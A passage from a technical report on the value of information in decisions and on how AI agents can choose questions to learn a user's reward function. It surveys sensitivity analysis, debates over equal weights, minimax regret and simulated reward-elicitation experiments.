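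The quality-of-life weights also look more useful when learned together with other parameters. Learning both the weight for radiation and the chance of survival after radiation is worth 3.29% of the 108 weeks. Learning the chance of survival alone is worth less than 2.7%, so the weight adds at least 0.59 percentage points, or more than four days. A doctor who already had good survival data would therefore have more reason to ask about quality of life than the EVPPI of the weight alone suggests.

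### A flood basin, a waste repository and three protection systems

In Straub and colleagues' worked example, a planner chooses among three systems that protect against an uncertain load. The systems cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million, with expected damage of €5.31 million, €0.84 million and €0.12 million, respectively. The middle system has the lowest total expected cost, €15.84 million. The last column of the table gives the EVPPI divided by the probability of a decision change.

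| Parameter | EVPPI | Probability of decision change | Average gain per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the cheapest system | €459,000 | 0.36 | €1.3 million |
| Typical size of the load | €336,000 | 0.37 | €0.9 million |
| Capacity of the middle system | €81,000 | 0.07 | €1.2 million |
| Cost of failure | €2,000 | 0.01 | about €0.2 million |
| Capacity of the dearest system | 0 | 0 | none |

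Learning the value of either of the first two parameters is almost equally likely to change the decision. But the capacity of the cheapest system has clearly the highest EVPPI, because learning it gains about 40% more per decision change.

That capacity has no effect on the damage if the planner builds the middle system. A tornado diagram or Sobol indices for the preferred system alone would therefore have given a score of zero to the parameter most valuable to learn. The cost of failure is the parameter most like a weight in a reward function, since it sets how much each unit of excess load matters. Its standard deviation is a third of its mean, yet learning it exactly is worth only €2,000.

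Straub and colleagues also studied a flood basin on the Bavarian Danube, using an interim version of a model with 14 uncertain factors. Building and maintaining the basin would cost €41.8 million and reduce expected flood damage by €48.5 million, so building it is the better choice under the model. They compared information values with Sobol indices for three factors.

| Factor | EVPPI | Sobol index |
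|---|---|---|
| Indirect damage, as a proportion of direct damage | €215,000 | 0.34 |
| Error in the heights of the dikes | €200 | 0.05 |
| Flow through a broken dike | 0 | 0.01 |

Both measures rank the factors in the same order, but the index for indirect damage is about seven times the index for dike heights, while the EVPPI for indirect damage is about a thousand times the EVPPI for dike heights. A study of indirect damage is worth at most its EVPPI, €215,000, to this decision.

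The search for a Swiss nuclear waste site is a more extreme case. The rate of rock uplift has a large Sobol index at all three sites, because faster uplift means more erosion and a higher chance of exposing the waste. But its EVPPI is zero, because Nördlich Lägern has the lowest chance of exposure at every rate of uplift. The EVPPI of uplift and the base level of erosion together is also zero, and Straub and colleagues conclude that no further information about the model's parameters would change the choice.

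The comparison also did not require an estimate of how bad exposure would be. The analysis assumes the same harm at every site, so the harm multiplies all three scores by the same factor and cannot change their order. However, erosion was only one of 13 criteria in the actual selection, and the analysis ignored differences in cost. A parameter that does not affect this comparison could still matter when the planners weigh erosion against something else.

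Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2021) address this kind of conflict between measures by proposing that an input's importance should match its information value to the person writing the report, who wants the report to be as good as possible. The right measure then depends on what the report is for. For example, a geologist who has to report the probability of exposure should still study uplift.

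### When one preference decides whether another matters

The Danube results assume a discount rate of 2% a year. This rate is a preference parameter because it sets how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay. At 1%, the basin's expected net benefit rises from €6.8 million to €27.7 million and the EVPPI of every factor falls to practically zero, but the Sobol indices stay the same. The information values are highest at about 2.5%, where the expected costs and benefits balance.

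In *Probabilistic One-Way Sensitivity Analysis*, a 2016 presentation to the Society for Medical Decision Making, Awotwe, Paulden and colleagues compared two genomic tests for early breast cancer. They criticised the usual tornado diagram for holding other parameters fixed even when the parameters are correlated. They also objected to its usual output, the ratio of extra cost to extra health, partly because different results can share the same ratio.

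Their modified diagram replaces each bar with a probability curve. They fixed each of three parameters (a probability, a health utility and a cost) at a series of values and simulated the other parameters. They plotted the distribution of the net benefit in pounds and drew a line at zero, where the better test changes. The curves are ordered by EVPPI, with the highest at the top.

The results depend on willingness to pay, the amount a health service will spend to gain one year of life in full health. At £20,000, only the probability contributes to uncertainty about the decision. At £30,000, all three parameters contribute, the probability most, then the utility, then the cost.

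As a hypothetical example, suppose one test costs £3,000 more than the other and provides extra health worth either 0.08 or 0.14 of a healthy year, with equal probability, depending on how patients value a particular state of health.

- At £20,000 a year, the dearer test is worse by £1,400 or £200. Nobody should buy it, so learning how patients value that state is worth nothing.
- At £30,000, it is worse by £600 or better by £1,200. It is £300 better on average, and learning how patients value the state is worth 0.5 × £600 = £300.
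- Above £37,500, it is better in both cases, and the information is again worth nothing.

For an agent, an answer about one preference can thus make a question about another worth asking, or remove the need for it.

### The dispute over equal weights

Multi-attribute choice ranks options by a weighted sum of their scores on several attributes, the same form as the reward functions at the start of this report. In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether eliciting the weights was necessary. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found in 1974 that equal weights, and even random ones, performed nearly as well as the best weights in graduate admissions, psychiatric diagnosis and an abstract task. Howard Wainer argued in 1976 that equal weights do almost as well as optimal ones under very general conditions.

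McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, sets out the mathematics for two attributes with equal variance. Let w be the true weight on the first attribute, 1 − w the weight on the second, and ρ the correlation between the two attributes across the options. The correlation between the true evaluations and those with equal weights is

r = √[ (1 + ρ) / (2 − 4w(1 − w)(1 − ρ)) ]

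Let ρ be the correlation between two attributes, and r the correlation between equal-weight evaluations and the true evaluations. If the attributes are uncorrelated and one deserves three times the weight of the other, r is 0.89. If ρ is zero or positive, r never falls below 0.71, however unequal the true weights are. But if ρ is −0.93 and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights account for only about 12% of the variance in the true evaluations.

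Equal weighting adds the two attribute scores together. When the attributes conflict, an option that gains on one loses about as much on the other, so the sum hardly varies. The options differ mainly in which attribute they score higher on, and the sum doesn't reflect that difference.

Wainer's theorem requires positive correlations among attributes. McClelland replies that real decisions rarely meet this condition once one removes the dominated options, meaning those for which another option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Test scores and grades rise together among all applicants to a graduate school, but a student who is strong on both dominates one who is weak on both, so the committee needs weights only when one student has higher scores and the other has higher grades.

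Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, report an unpublished 1973 simulation by David Seaver that shows the effect. Seaver scored 1,000 options, 100 of them nondominated, on five attributes. The true weights were in the ratio 81:49:25:9:1. The table shows how well evaluations using other weights correlated with evaluations using the true weights.

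| Weights | All 1,000 options | 100 nondominated options |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 (right order, too flat) | 0.970 | 0.959 |
| Equal | 0.752 | 0.514 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 (reversed order) | 0.335 | −0.157 |

Nine of the ten correlations between pairs of attributes were negative among the nondominated options. Weights that ranked the attributes correctly still did very well on these options, although they gave the top attribute 36% of the total weight instead of 49%.

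Removing dominated options makes the correlation between equal-weight and true-weight evaluations less misleading, but it doesn't change which option equal weights choose, because positive weights never select a dominated option. Stillwell and Edwards give an example of eight imaginary cars scored on four attributes, with true weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Equal weights choose a car worth 65.1 on the true weights, when another is worth 78.7. The correlation is about 0.91 over all eight cars and 0.90 over the four nondominated ones, so neither figure indicates the 17% loss.

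Changing the weights has changed the choice in some real decisions but not in others. J. R. Newman applied the Automobile Club of Southern California's weights for 11 attributes to 24 cars. The car that ranked first under equal weights scored 59 on the club's weights, while the best car scored 68. The best car also ranked first under weights based only on the rank order of the attributes.

School board members in Los Angeles had judged weights for a scheme with 144 detailed criteria to compare seven desegregation plans. Stillwell and Edwards found that equal weights reproduced the overall evaluations less well than any of four rank-based methods, with correlations of at most 0.92 against at least 0.98. But every method, including equal weights, put the same plan first, so the board could have identified the top plan without judging any weights.

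Rank-based weights can also fail. The same authors re-analysed a comparison of six hypothetical nuclear waste sites on seven attributes, based on the judgements of ten experts. One rank-based method, which sets weights in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, gave the most important attribute 39% of the total weight, compared with the experts' 27%. Its ranking of the sites had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.73 for equal weights and 0.87 for a rank-based method whose weights fall in equal steps.

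Most of the uncertainty in the weights came from disagreement between experts. When each expert judged the weights twice, the two sets had an average correlation of 0.93. Between different experts the average was only 0.39, and for one pair it was negative. For an agent with a new user, finding out which kind of person it is serving would probably be more useful than asking the same person to refine a weight.

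### The flat maximum

McClelland also measures how much a decision-maker loses by using the wrong weights. In one example, the nondominated options lie on a quarter circle, so their scores satisfy x₁² + x₂² = 1, and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The best option scores 0.95 and 0.32 on the two attributes and is worth 0.79. A decision-maker who uses equal weights picks the option that scores 0.71 on both, which is worth 0.71, a loss of 10%. Reversing the weights raises the loss to 40%.

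On this curve, the decision-maker keeps a share of the maximum value equal to the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated pairs of weights, treated as vectors. The cosine is almost flat near zero, so small errors lose little value. An error of 10 degrees loses 1.5%, and one of 20 degrees loses 6%. If the true weight on an attribute is 0.25, any estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 keeps at least 95% of the value.

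In decision analysts' experience, refining the numbers in a decision problem rarely changes the decision once those numbers are precise enough, a pattern they call the flat maximum. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013), a study of a diagnostic system, starts from this observation.

The flat maximum limits the value of precise elicitation, and most of the benefit comes from finding out which attribute matters more. Suppose an agent chooses from the quarter circle and thinks the first weight is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75. Without asking, it would act on the mean of 0.5, and learning the weight is worth 0.083. If the two possible weights are instead 0.15 and 0.35, the agent already knows that the second attribute matters more, and learning the weight is worth only 0.010.

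McClelland's analysis of police ammunition in Denver gives a similar result with few options. Experts scored 80 types of bullet on two conflicting aims, stopping an attacker and avoiding severe injury. Only three types could be best under any choice of weights. If w is the weight on stopping an attacker, the values of these three types are 1 − w, 0.86 − 0.58w and w, and the best type changes at w = 0.33 and w = 0.54.

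If every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the middle type has the highest expected value without further information, at 0.57. Learning w exactly raises the expected value to 0.757. Asking only which aim matters more raises it to 0.75, so one question with two possible answers provides 96% of the benefit. But if the police get the order of the aims wrong, acting as though w were 0.6 when it is 0.4, they keep only 64% of the best value.

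How precisely it is worth eliciting weights depends on the trade-off between the attributes. McClelland finds that equal weights never lose more than about 8% when one option comes close to the maximum on both attributes. When every gain on one attribute brings an almost equal loss on the other, it is critical to know which weight is larger, but putting all the weight on that attribute then loses less than 10%. Accurate weights matter most for trade-offs between these two extremes.

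### From short lists to many policies

These decisions involved short lists, such as two tests, three sites or seven plans. An agent that plans over many steps may have thousands of policies, but it can discard most of them. Similarly, 77 of the 80 bullets could be ruled out because no weights made them best. The agent can rule out any policy whose frequencies lie inside the polytope of achievable frequencies. An agent that optimises a reward with positive weights never prefers a dominated policy, so it cannot rely on the positive correlations that make equal weights safe and has to check how sharply its best policies conflict.

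The number of available policies also affects which measure is informative. Suppose the agent can choose only the two ends or the middle of the quarter circle. The middle is best for every weight from 0.29 to 0.71. If the weight is equally likely to be 0.35 or 0.65, learning it cannot change the decision, so learning it has no value. If the whole curve is available, learning the weight always changes the best option, so the probability of a decision change is 1, but the gain is only 0.031. For an agent that can adjust its policy finely, the probability of a decision change would make almost every preference look important, and only the EVPPI would show how little most of them matter. Straub and colleagues define the probability of a decision change only for separate alternatives.

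Their continuous version of the protection example supports the same conclusion. When the planner can choose any capacity instead of one of three systems, the EVPPI of the cost of failure rises from €2,000 to €61,000. Part of the rise may come from a different model of capacity, but a planner with a free choice can also adjust the capacity slightly whenever the cost estimate changes.

But adding an option can also make information less valuable. If Denver had only the two extreme types of bullet, learning w would be worth 0.25, compared with 0.187 when the middle type is also available. A good compromise reduces the loss from not knowing the preferences. Before asking anything, an agent can therefore look for a policy that does reasonably well under all the rewards it considers plausible.

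The agent must also consider how much its policies differ on each attribute. In the nuclear waste study, the sites covered only 22.5% of the scale for one attribute, the distance from the waste to the nearest point used by the public. Stillwell and Edwards reduced that attribute's weight in proportion before comparing the methods. Someone who says that safety matters twice as much as cost has not specified what range of safety they have in mind, and the available policies may all be about equally safe.

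These studies are also limited as evidence for an agent that has to elicit preferences. Felli and Hazen, and Straub and colleagues, calculated the value of information under an assumed prior, but did not collect the information to see whether decisions improved. Stillwell and Edwards treated people's stated weights as the true ones. They defend this with experiments in which people learned to judge by a known set of weights and then described those weights well. Those experiments are evidence that people can report weights they have practised using, which is easier than stating weights for a choice they have never faced.

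## Simulated elicitation of reward functions

Researchers can use simulation to test whether collecting information improves an agent's decisions. A program with a known reward answers the agent's questions, so researchers can calculate the regret of the agent's policy after each answer and count the questions needed to reduce it.

### Asking until the expected loss is small

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) reports an early experiment with simulated users based on real patients. In the decision it models, a pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, or neither, and then decides whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. The best strategy depends on her age and on how she values outcomes such as a miscarriage or the birth of a child with Down's syndrome. The model has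 108 outcomes, too many to ask about one by one.

An earlier study had elicited utility functions from 51 women. The researchers fitted a prior to four fifths of these functions, used the rest as simulated patients, and rotated the groups until every woman had served as a patient. With each patient, the agent repeats four steps:

1. It finds the strategy with the highest expected value under its current beliefs.
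2. It samples utility functions from those beliefs and averages the regret of the strategy over them.
3. If this expected loss is below a threshold, it recommends the strategy and stops.
4. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest EVSI, treating it as the last, and updates its beliefs.

The expected loss in step 2 is the EVPI, which is £4.10 in the original booking. An agent with a threshold of £3 would therefore ask whether the user strongly dislikes flying. If 20% of answers are wrong, a "no" reduces the EVPI to £1.11, and the agent books the flight. A "yes" raises it to £6.23, because the agent now favours the train even though most people who say "yes" like flying. The agent should then look for another question.

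Each question in the experiment is a standard gamble, with a probability p of the best outcome. Interviewers usually vary p until the person is indifferent, then move on to the next outcome. The agent instead picks whichever outcome and value of p have the highest EVSI. It only has to check the values of p at which two strategies tie, because Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best value is always one of these when the utilities are independent.

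With the looser of two thresholds, the agent asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the patient's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. With the stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. The agent usually overestimated its remaining loss, so it tended to ask too many questions.

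Some recommendations were bad despite these averages. The largest loss was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the stricter one, because the stopping rule limits the expected loss, not the loss to any particular patient. The questions also became harder as p moved closer to the patient's point of indifference, from an average distance of 0.41 in the first question to 0.13 in the third. The simulated patients answered both questions equally well, but real patients might not.

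### Minimax regret

An agent that wants a guarantee for every user can minimise its worst regret instead of its average regret. Let R be the set of rewards it still considers possible, V(π, r) the value of policy π under reward r, and V*(r) the optimal value under r. Then

worst regret(π) = the largest V*(r) − V(π, r) over all r in R

The agent follows the policy with the smallest worst regret, and that smallest value is the minimax regret.

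In the original booking, the flight's lead over the train is £15, £3, −£35 or −£47, depending on s and h. The worst regret is therefore £47 for the flight and £15 for the train, so under minimax regret the agent books the train. The train has the higher average regret, at £8.10 compared with £4.10 for the flight. Minimax regret does not depend on how rare the users who dislike flying are, so the agent would still book the train if they were one in a million. If the agent can choose at random, it can reduce its worst expected regret to £11.37 by booking the flight 24% of the time.

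Regan and Boutilier compare this criterion with maximin, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Suppose the user could also stay at home and do something worth £300. A maximin agent would leave the user at home, because the train might be worth only £200 and the flight only £153. But staying at home has a worst regret of £315, since the flight might be worth £615. The train's worst regret is £100, so a minimax regret agent books the train.

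The agent can also use minimax regret to choose its questions. In the original booking, learning h reduces the minimax regret to zero whatever the answer, while learning s can leave it at £15. The agent should therefore ask about h, which also has the higher EVPPI. In the variant where nine in ten users mildly dislike flying and one in ten loves it, learning h leaves a minimax regret of at most £5, while learning s can leave it at £7. The agent therefore still asks about h, even though s has a slightly higher EVPPI.

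Lazzati and Metelli apply the same worst-case reasoning to other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations in different environments. They measure how much each kind would reduce the remaining uncertainty for a given use of the reward, and choose the kind with the largest worst-case reduction.

For an agent that acts over many steps, Regan and Boutilier calculate minimax regret by pitting the agent against an imaginary adversary:

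1. Find the policy with the smallest worst regret against a short list of rewards.
2. Search all the possible rewards for the one that gives this policy the most regret.
3. If this regret is no larger than the figure from step 1, stop. Otherwise add the reward to the list and repeat.

The search in step 2 is slow, but an approximate version had an average error well below 10% and took less than three seconds per calculation in the largest task.

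### Weighting uncertainty by visitation frequency

Regan and Boutilier's agent knows only a lower and upper bound on each reward r(s, a). It asks whether a reward is above the midpoint of its interval, so either answer halves the interval. The simplest rule is to ask about the reward with the widest interval, but a wide interval matters little if the agent rarely collects that reward.

They therefore weight each interval by visitation frequency. Let Δ(s, a) be the interval's width, η₁ the frequencies of the agent's minimax policy, and η₂ those of the adversary's policy, the one that could beat it by the most. The agent asks about the reward with the highest

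Δ(s, a) × max( η₁(s, a), η₂(s, a) )

In the trip with a connection, suppose the flight's advantage f is between £5 and £15 and the night bus's cost b is between £20 and £120. If the agent must pick one of the three policies, flying with the hotel as a fallback has the smallest worst-case regret, £8. The adversary's policy is to fly and take the bus. Both policies always include the flight, so f scores 10 × 1 = 10. The adversary's policy uses the bus on a fifth of trips, so b scores 100 × 0.2 = 20, and the agent asks about b.

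The first test of the rule used 20 random problems, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 reward parameters. The simulated user answered every question correctly. With the weighted rule, the agent reached a minimax regret of zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per parameter. The total width of the intervals was still 67.8% of its original value. Halving the widest interval each time cut the total width to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly. With the weighted rule, the agent ignored most parameters and asked up to eight questions about a few important ones.

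The agent usually had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, but needed the remaining questions to prove that the policy was nearly optimal. An agent that trusts a prior can skip many of those remaining questions by stopping when its expected loss is small, as in the prenatal experiment.

A second task was to divide three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. It had 900 reward parameters, and each answer would require heavy computation by a server. Regret was close to zero after 200 questions. The agent asked about 106.5 different parameters on average (12%), compared with 68% when the same kind of weighting was used with maximin policies. It helped that the agent knew a server's utility never falls as its resources or demand increase.

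Weighting by frequency is only a rule of thumb, and it can mislead in the same way as a tornado diagram drawn for one option. If f could lie anywhere between £5 and £30, it would score 25 and the agent would ask about f before b. But f adds the same amount to both policies being compared, so neither answer would reduce the worst regret below £8. The difference between the two policies' frequencies would be a better weight in this case, because it is zero for the flight.

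### Information about the reward

Much of the later research chose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward. If H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, the gain from a question is

H(answer) − E[ H(answer | reward) ]

The first term favours questions whose answers the agent can't predict. The second penalises questions whose answers would be almost random even if the agent knew the reward.

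*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses this measure to improve on inverse reward design, which treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts her agent's reward until the agent picks the best flight on a list, a $7 daytime flight without stops. She never notices that she has left out the penalty for overnight flights, and the agent later buys an overnight flight.

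Their method would ask Alice to choose between two reward functions, one that leads to an $8 daytime flight and one that leads to a $6 overnight flight. She wouldn't buy either from the current list, so her answer can't improve the present booking. But the agent can use it to decide what to do with the next list, a benefit that the theorem on decision queries doesn't account for.

The researchers tested the method on two tasks: choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and navigating a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. They picked the true reward at random from a million candidates, asked 20 questions, and measured regret in 100 new environments. Questions chosen for information gain led to substantially lower regret than random questions or the original method. Building each question one option at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random questions.

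The flight task was very unlikely to reveal the weakness of information gain, because every feature has the same distribution and varies in every test environment. All the weights therefore matter about equally, and there are no parameters like M to waste questions on.

In another test, the true reward included interactions between features, but the agent assumed a weighted sum. The entropy of its beliefs about the reward parameters became low while its regret stayed high. An agent can therefore be almost certain about its reward parameters and still make poor choices, so it isn't safe to stop asking questions just because entropy is low.

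In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) object that many different parameters produce the same behaviour, so questions that distinguish between them can be wasted. Their rule scores how well two reward functions drawn from the agent's beliefs would agree on whatever matters for the task, such as the ranking of possible behaviours. The agent asks the question that should produce the most agreement.

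In the original booking example, two reward functions agree if they lead to the same booking. The reward functions of two random users agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Learning h raises this to 100%, so the agent asks about h, as it does with wishful query projection. Ellis and colleagues tested their rule on a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and a language task. They report improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning rewards that transfer to new settings.

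They built on two earlier attempts to focus on behaviour. Nils Wilde and colleagues proposed showing the user the best behaviour for each of two plausible rewards, chosen so that optimising the wrong reward would lose the most value. This requires a fast way to find the best behaviour for any reward. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts from a set of plausibly optimal policies, finds the pair whose difference in value is most uncertain, and chooses questions that help tell them apart.

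### The value of asking now

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) choose questions by their expected value of sample information (EVSI). While carrying out a task, their agent can ask the user to choose between two actions. It asks the question with the highest EVSI if that value exceeds a threshold, which represents the burden of interrupting the user. The formula printed in the paper takes the maximum before averaging over the possible rewards. This would give every question a value of zero, because beliefs after the answer average out to the beliefs before it. The paper's description in words, however, matches the standard definition.

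The experiments compared the value-based rule with asking at random times and with asking whenever the value of the best action was most uncertain. The tasks were navigating three grids, driving on a busy motorway and pushing a block to an unknown target. In driving and block pushing, the value-based rule achieved higher scores with fewer questions. Its threshold also carried over between the grids. In all three grids, the agent scored above 0.5 with five to ten questions once the threshold fell to about 0.0012.

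In the grids, asking when the value was most uncertain did even worse than asking at random. The agent could reach almost any target, so the expected value was similar whatever the target, and uncertainty about it was a poor indicator of when the agent had to choose a direction. Like a tornado diagram of the flight's value, this baseline measures uncertainty about value instead of uncertainty that affects the choice.

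To save computation, Myers and colleagues value each action by its Q* under the true reward, which assumes that the agent will know the reward after its next step. In the trip with a connection, this assumption holds for an agent that can message the user after a missed connection, but an agent that can't will overvalue the flight. They argue that the error partly corrects itself, because the agent will usually ask again when the choice arises.

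### Newer comparisons

Before 2025, most of these experiments compared a new rule for choosing questions with random questions or with a rule that differed in several ways. Newer studies hold the model of the user constant and change only what the questions are meant to find out.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that asks an expert to show what to do in a chosen state. One of the agent's rules chooses the state to learn about the reward. Another chooses it to learn about the mistakes of the apprentice policy, the policy the agent would follow on its current beliefs. Under this second rule, the agent considers, for each state and alternative action, whether the apprentice policy's action loses nothing, a little or a lot by comparison. It then requests the demonstration it expects to be most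 informative about these losses. A weighted version multiplies each loss by how often the apprentice policy visits the state.

The experiments used 16 random versions of each task. On a 10 × 10 grid with only two possible starting states, the weighted rule reached zero regret within 50 demonstrations. The rule based on information about the reward and the unweighted rule based on mistakes both did clearly worse. Targeting the policy was therefore not enough without weighting by visitation frequency. On an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the rules performed about equally well. Almost every state matters there, so information about the reward is also information about decisions.

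An agent that uses regret to decide when to ask for help can still ask in the wrong state. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first state one action gains 2 and the other loses 2, and both lead to the second state, where one action gains 10 and the other loses 10. The agent doesn't know which action is which, and is equally likely to start in either state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the possible regret is 11 from the first state and 10 from the second, so an agent following an older rule asks for help in the first. That reduces the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while help in the second state would reduce it to 1, because most of the regret measured from the first state comes from the choice in the second.

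They also prove an upper bound on the number of demonstrations the unweighted rule needs, but it is extremely loose. For a grid of 100 states with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and their target accuracy, the bound is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations.

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) considers two drugs for Parkinson's disease that affect 13 outcomes, including tremor, sleep and hallucinations. A simulated clinician compares pairs of outcome profiles, and the system must learn from these comparisons which drug suits each patient. The clinician's priorities depend on the patient's age and sex, so learning them fully requires comparisons for every kind of patient.

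Every rule used the same model and started from the same 20 random comparisons. The table shows the mean squared error, after 80 comparisons, in the estimated probability that the clinician would prefer a patient's outcome on one drug to the outcome on the other. Errors are in thousandths, averaged over 15 runs.

| What the questions aim to learn | Drugs nearly identical | Moderate difference | Large difference |
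|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random questions) | 2.9 | 10.6 | 24.3 |
| The clinician's preferences in general | 1.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| The clinician's answers for relevant pairs of outcomes | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| The overall comparison of the drugs for each patient | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

When the drugs differ, asking questions that target preferences in general is only somewhat better than asking at random, and asking questions that target the comparison between the drugs is far better than either. With a moderate difference, the rule that targets the comparison also had about a quarter of the regret of the general rule. When the drugs are nearly identical, the three targeted rules tie, but the choice of drug then hardly matters.

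The advantage also shrinks as the number of questions grows. After 150 comparisons with a moderate difference, the error is 0.3 for the last rule, 0.4 for the rule about relevant pairs and 1.7 for the general rule. Aiming questions at the decision therefore helps most when people have time to answer only a few.

Even this rule measures information rather than benefit. It targets a precise estimate of each patient's probability, although the choice of drug depends only on whether that probability is above one half. None of these newer studies directly compares information gain with the EVSI of each question.

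Information gain remains common in recent work. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) finds it the best overall of three standard rules, but judges them by how well the learned model predicts a person's choices, not by the quality of the resulting decisions. In *QUIVER* (2026), a system can either test a design or ask about the user's preferences. It scores a test by the expected gain in utility and a question by the expected fall in entropy, then divides each score by its cost and compares the results. The comparison is unreliable because the scores are in different units.

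### What simulated users leave out

In most of these experiments, the agent started with a correct prior. Mindermann et al. and Bajgar et al. drew the true reward from the agent's prior. The prenatal experiment was more demanding because the agent advised women whose utilities had not been used to form its prior. In the driving task, Myers et al. also simulated drivers whose preferences were not among the 100 sets covered by the agent's beliefs.

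In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) measured how much a misleading prior hinders learning. A simulated robot arm carries a cup or a kitchen utensil and learns from ten demonstrations in which the teacher neglected one or two features, such as the distance to a person. The standard method treats the demonstrations as evidence about every feature, so the robot starts with false beliefs about the neglected ones and uses its first questions to correct them.

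The remedy keeps the robot's beliefs about well-taught features, discards those about neglected features and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Averaged over 20 set-ups, the corrected prior improved the reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. The robot must work out which features the teacher neglected. When it wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started from a worse position.

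Simulated users also tend to make errors at the rate the agent assumes. Mindermann and colleagues used the same error rate to generate the answers and to interpret them, and Bajgar's agent knows how reliably the expert acts. Under these conditions, asking a question can't reduce the expected value of the agent's decision, but it can when the agent is wrong about the error rate. Suppose an agent that assumes perfect answers asks whether the user strongly dislikes flying, and 40% of the answers are wrong. Acting on the answer leaves users 78p worse off on average than not asking, even before counting the time they spend answering.

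Minimax regret is even more vulnerable to wrong answers. Regan and Boutilier's agent permanently rules out every reward that conflicts with an answer, so a single mistake can exclude the true reward. The agent may then report a worst-case regret of zero for a policy that serves the user badly. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to later work.

Merker and colleagues also simulated a user who considers only the features that the robot asks about. With one neglected feature, this helped at first, but performance later declined. The answers showed how the user felt about that feature but not how to balance it against the others, and the robot came to give it too much weight.

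Finally, the test problems are small. Regan and Boutilier's largest had 900 reward parameters, and Bajgar's grids had at most 100 states. Most decision-focused rules need good policies for many possible rewards, which takes far more computation in a realistic task. Myers and colleagues had to train a separate driving policy for each of their 100 sets of preferences before the agent could ask its first question.

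The researchers also supplied the list of features that might matter. Mindermann and colleagues point out that their method cannot learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment. If Alice's list had included no overnight flights, her choices could not have shown that she would pay $3 to avoid one.

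## Experiments that change the reward and retrain the agent

An agent that controls a satellite or a robot arm usually can't work out its best policy for every reward it considers possible, the way an agent in a small grid or on a two-step trip can. Its policy is a neural network that developers must retrain for each new reward, and the training may not find the best policy. To see how such an agent depends on its reward parameters, researchers change a weight, retrain the agent and compare the results.

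### One weight at a time

The experiment in *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (Li, 2026) is the closest match to a tornado diagram. Its agent divides bandwidth among the 19 beams of a simulated satellite. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms: the total data rate, fairness between beams, and penalties for outages, switching and overflowing queues. For each of three unfamiliar traffic patterns, Li changed one weight by 20%, held the other four fixed, and trained the agent for 50,000 steps, a tenth of a full run. Li then measured the change in the total data rate in megabits per second (Mbps). The table shows which weight increase raised the data rate most under each pattern.

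| Traffic pattern | Weight raised by 20% | Change in data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Demand rises and falls in waves | Switching penalty | +157.1 Mbps |
| Demand is extremely uneven between beams | Switching penalty | +130.0 Mbps |
| Many devices each need little bandwidth | Total data rate | +35.2 Mbps |

The effects of the switching penalty look very large for a 20% change, given that the better agents in the study reached 300 to 360 Mbps in full runs, but chance may account for much of them. Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", and two runs with identical rewards can end with very different results. Li doesn't report how much results varied between seeds in the short runs. In the full runs, the standard deviation was 42 Mbps for three agents with fixed weights on familiar traffic, and 97 Mbps for eight agents whose weights kept changing.

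Even if none of the five weight increases had any effect, the best of the five results would show a gain of 49 Mbps on average with a standard deviation of 42 Mbps, or 113 Mbps with one of 97 Mbps. Li picked the best over three rounds of tests, which pushes these figures higher. That the switching penalty came top twice also means little, because by chance alone at least two of the three patterns would share a top weight about half the time.

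Li's full runs don't establish whether a higher switching penalty helps. Agents that used the weights recommended by the short runs, changing them as the traffic changed, averaged 103.3 Mbps. Agents with nearly constant weights reached 342.1 Mbps. Their switching weight never rose above 0.042, whereas the short runs had recommended 0.96 for demand that comes in waves. Li attributes the difference to the changes themselves, because an agent has to relearn how much each situation is worth whenever its weights change. That may be right, but then the effect of a higher penalty can't be separated from the effect of changing the weights.

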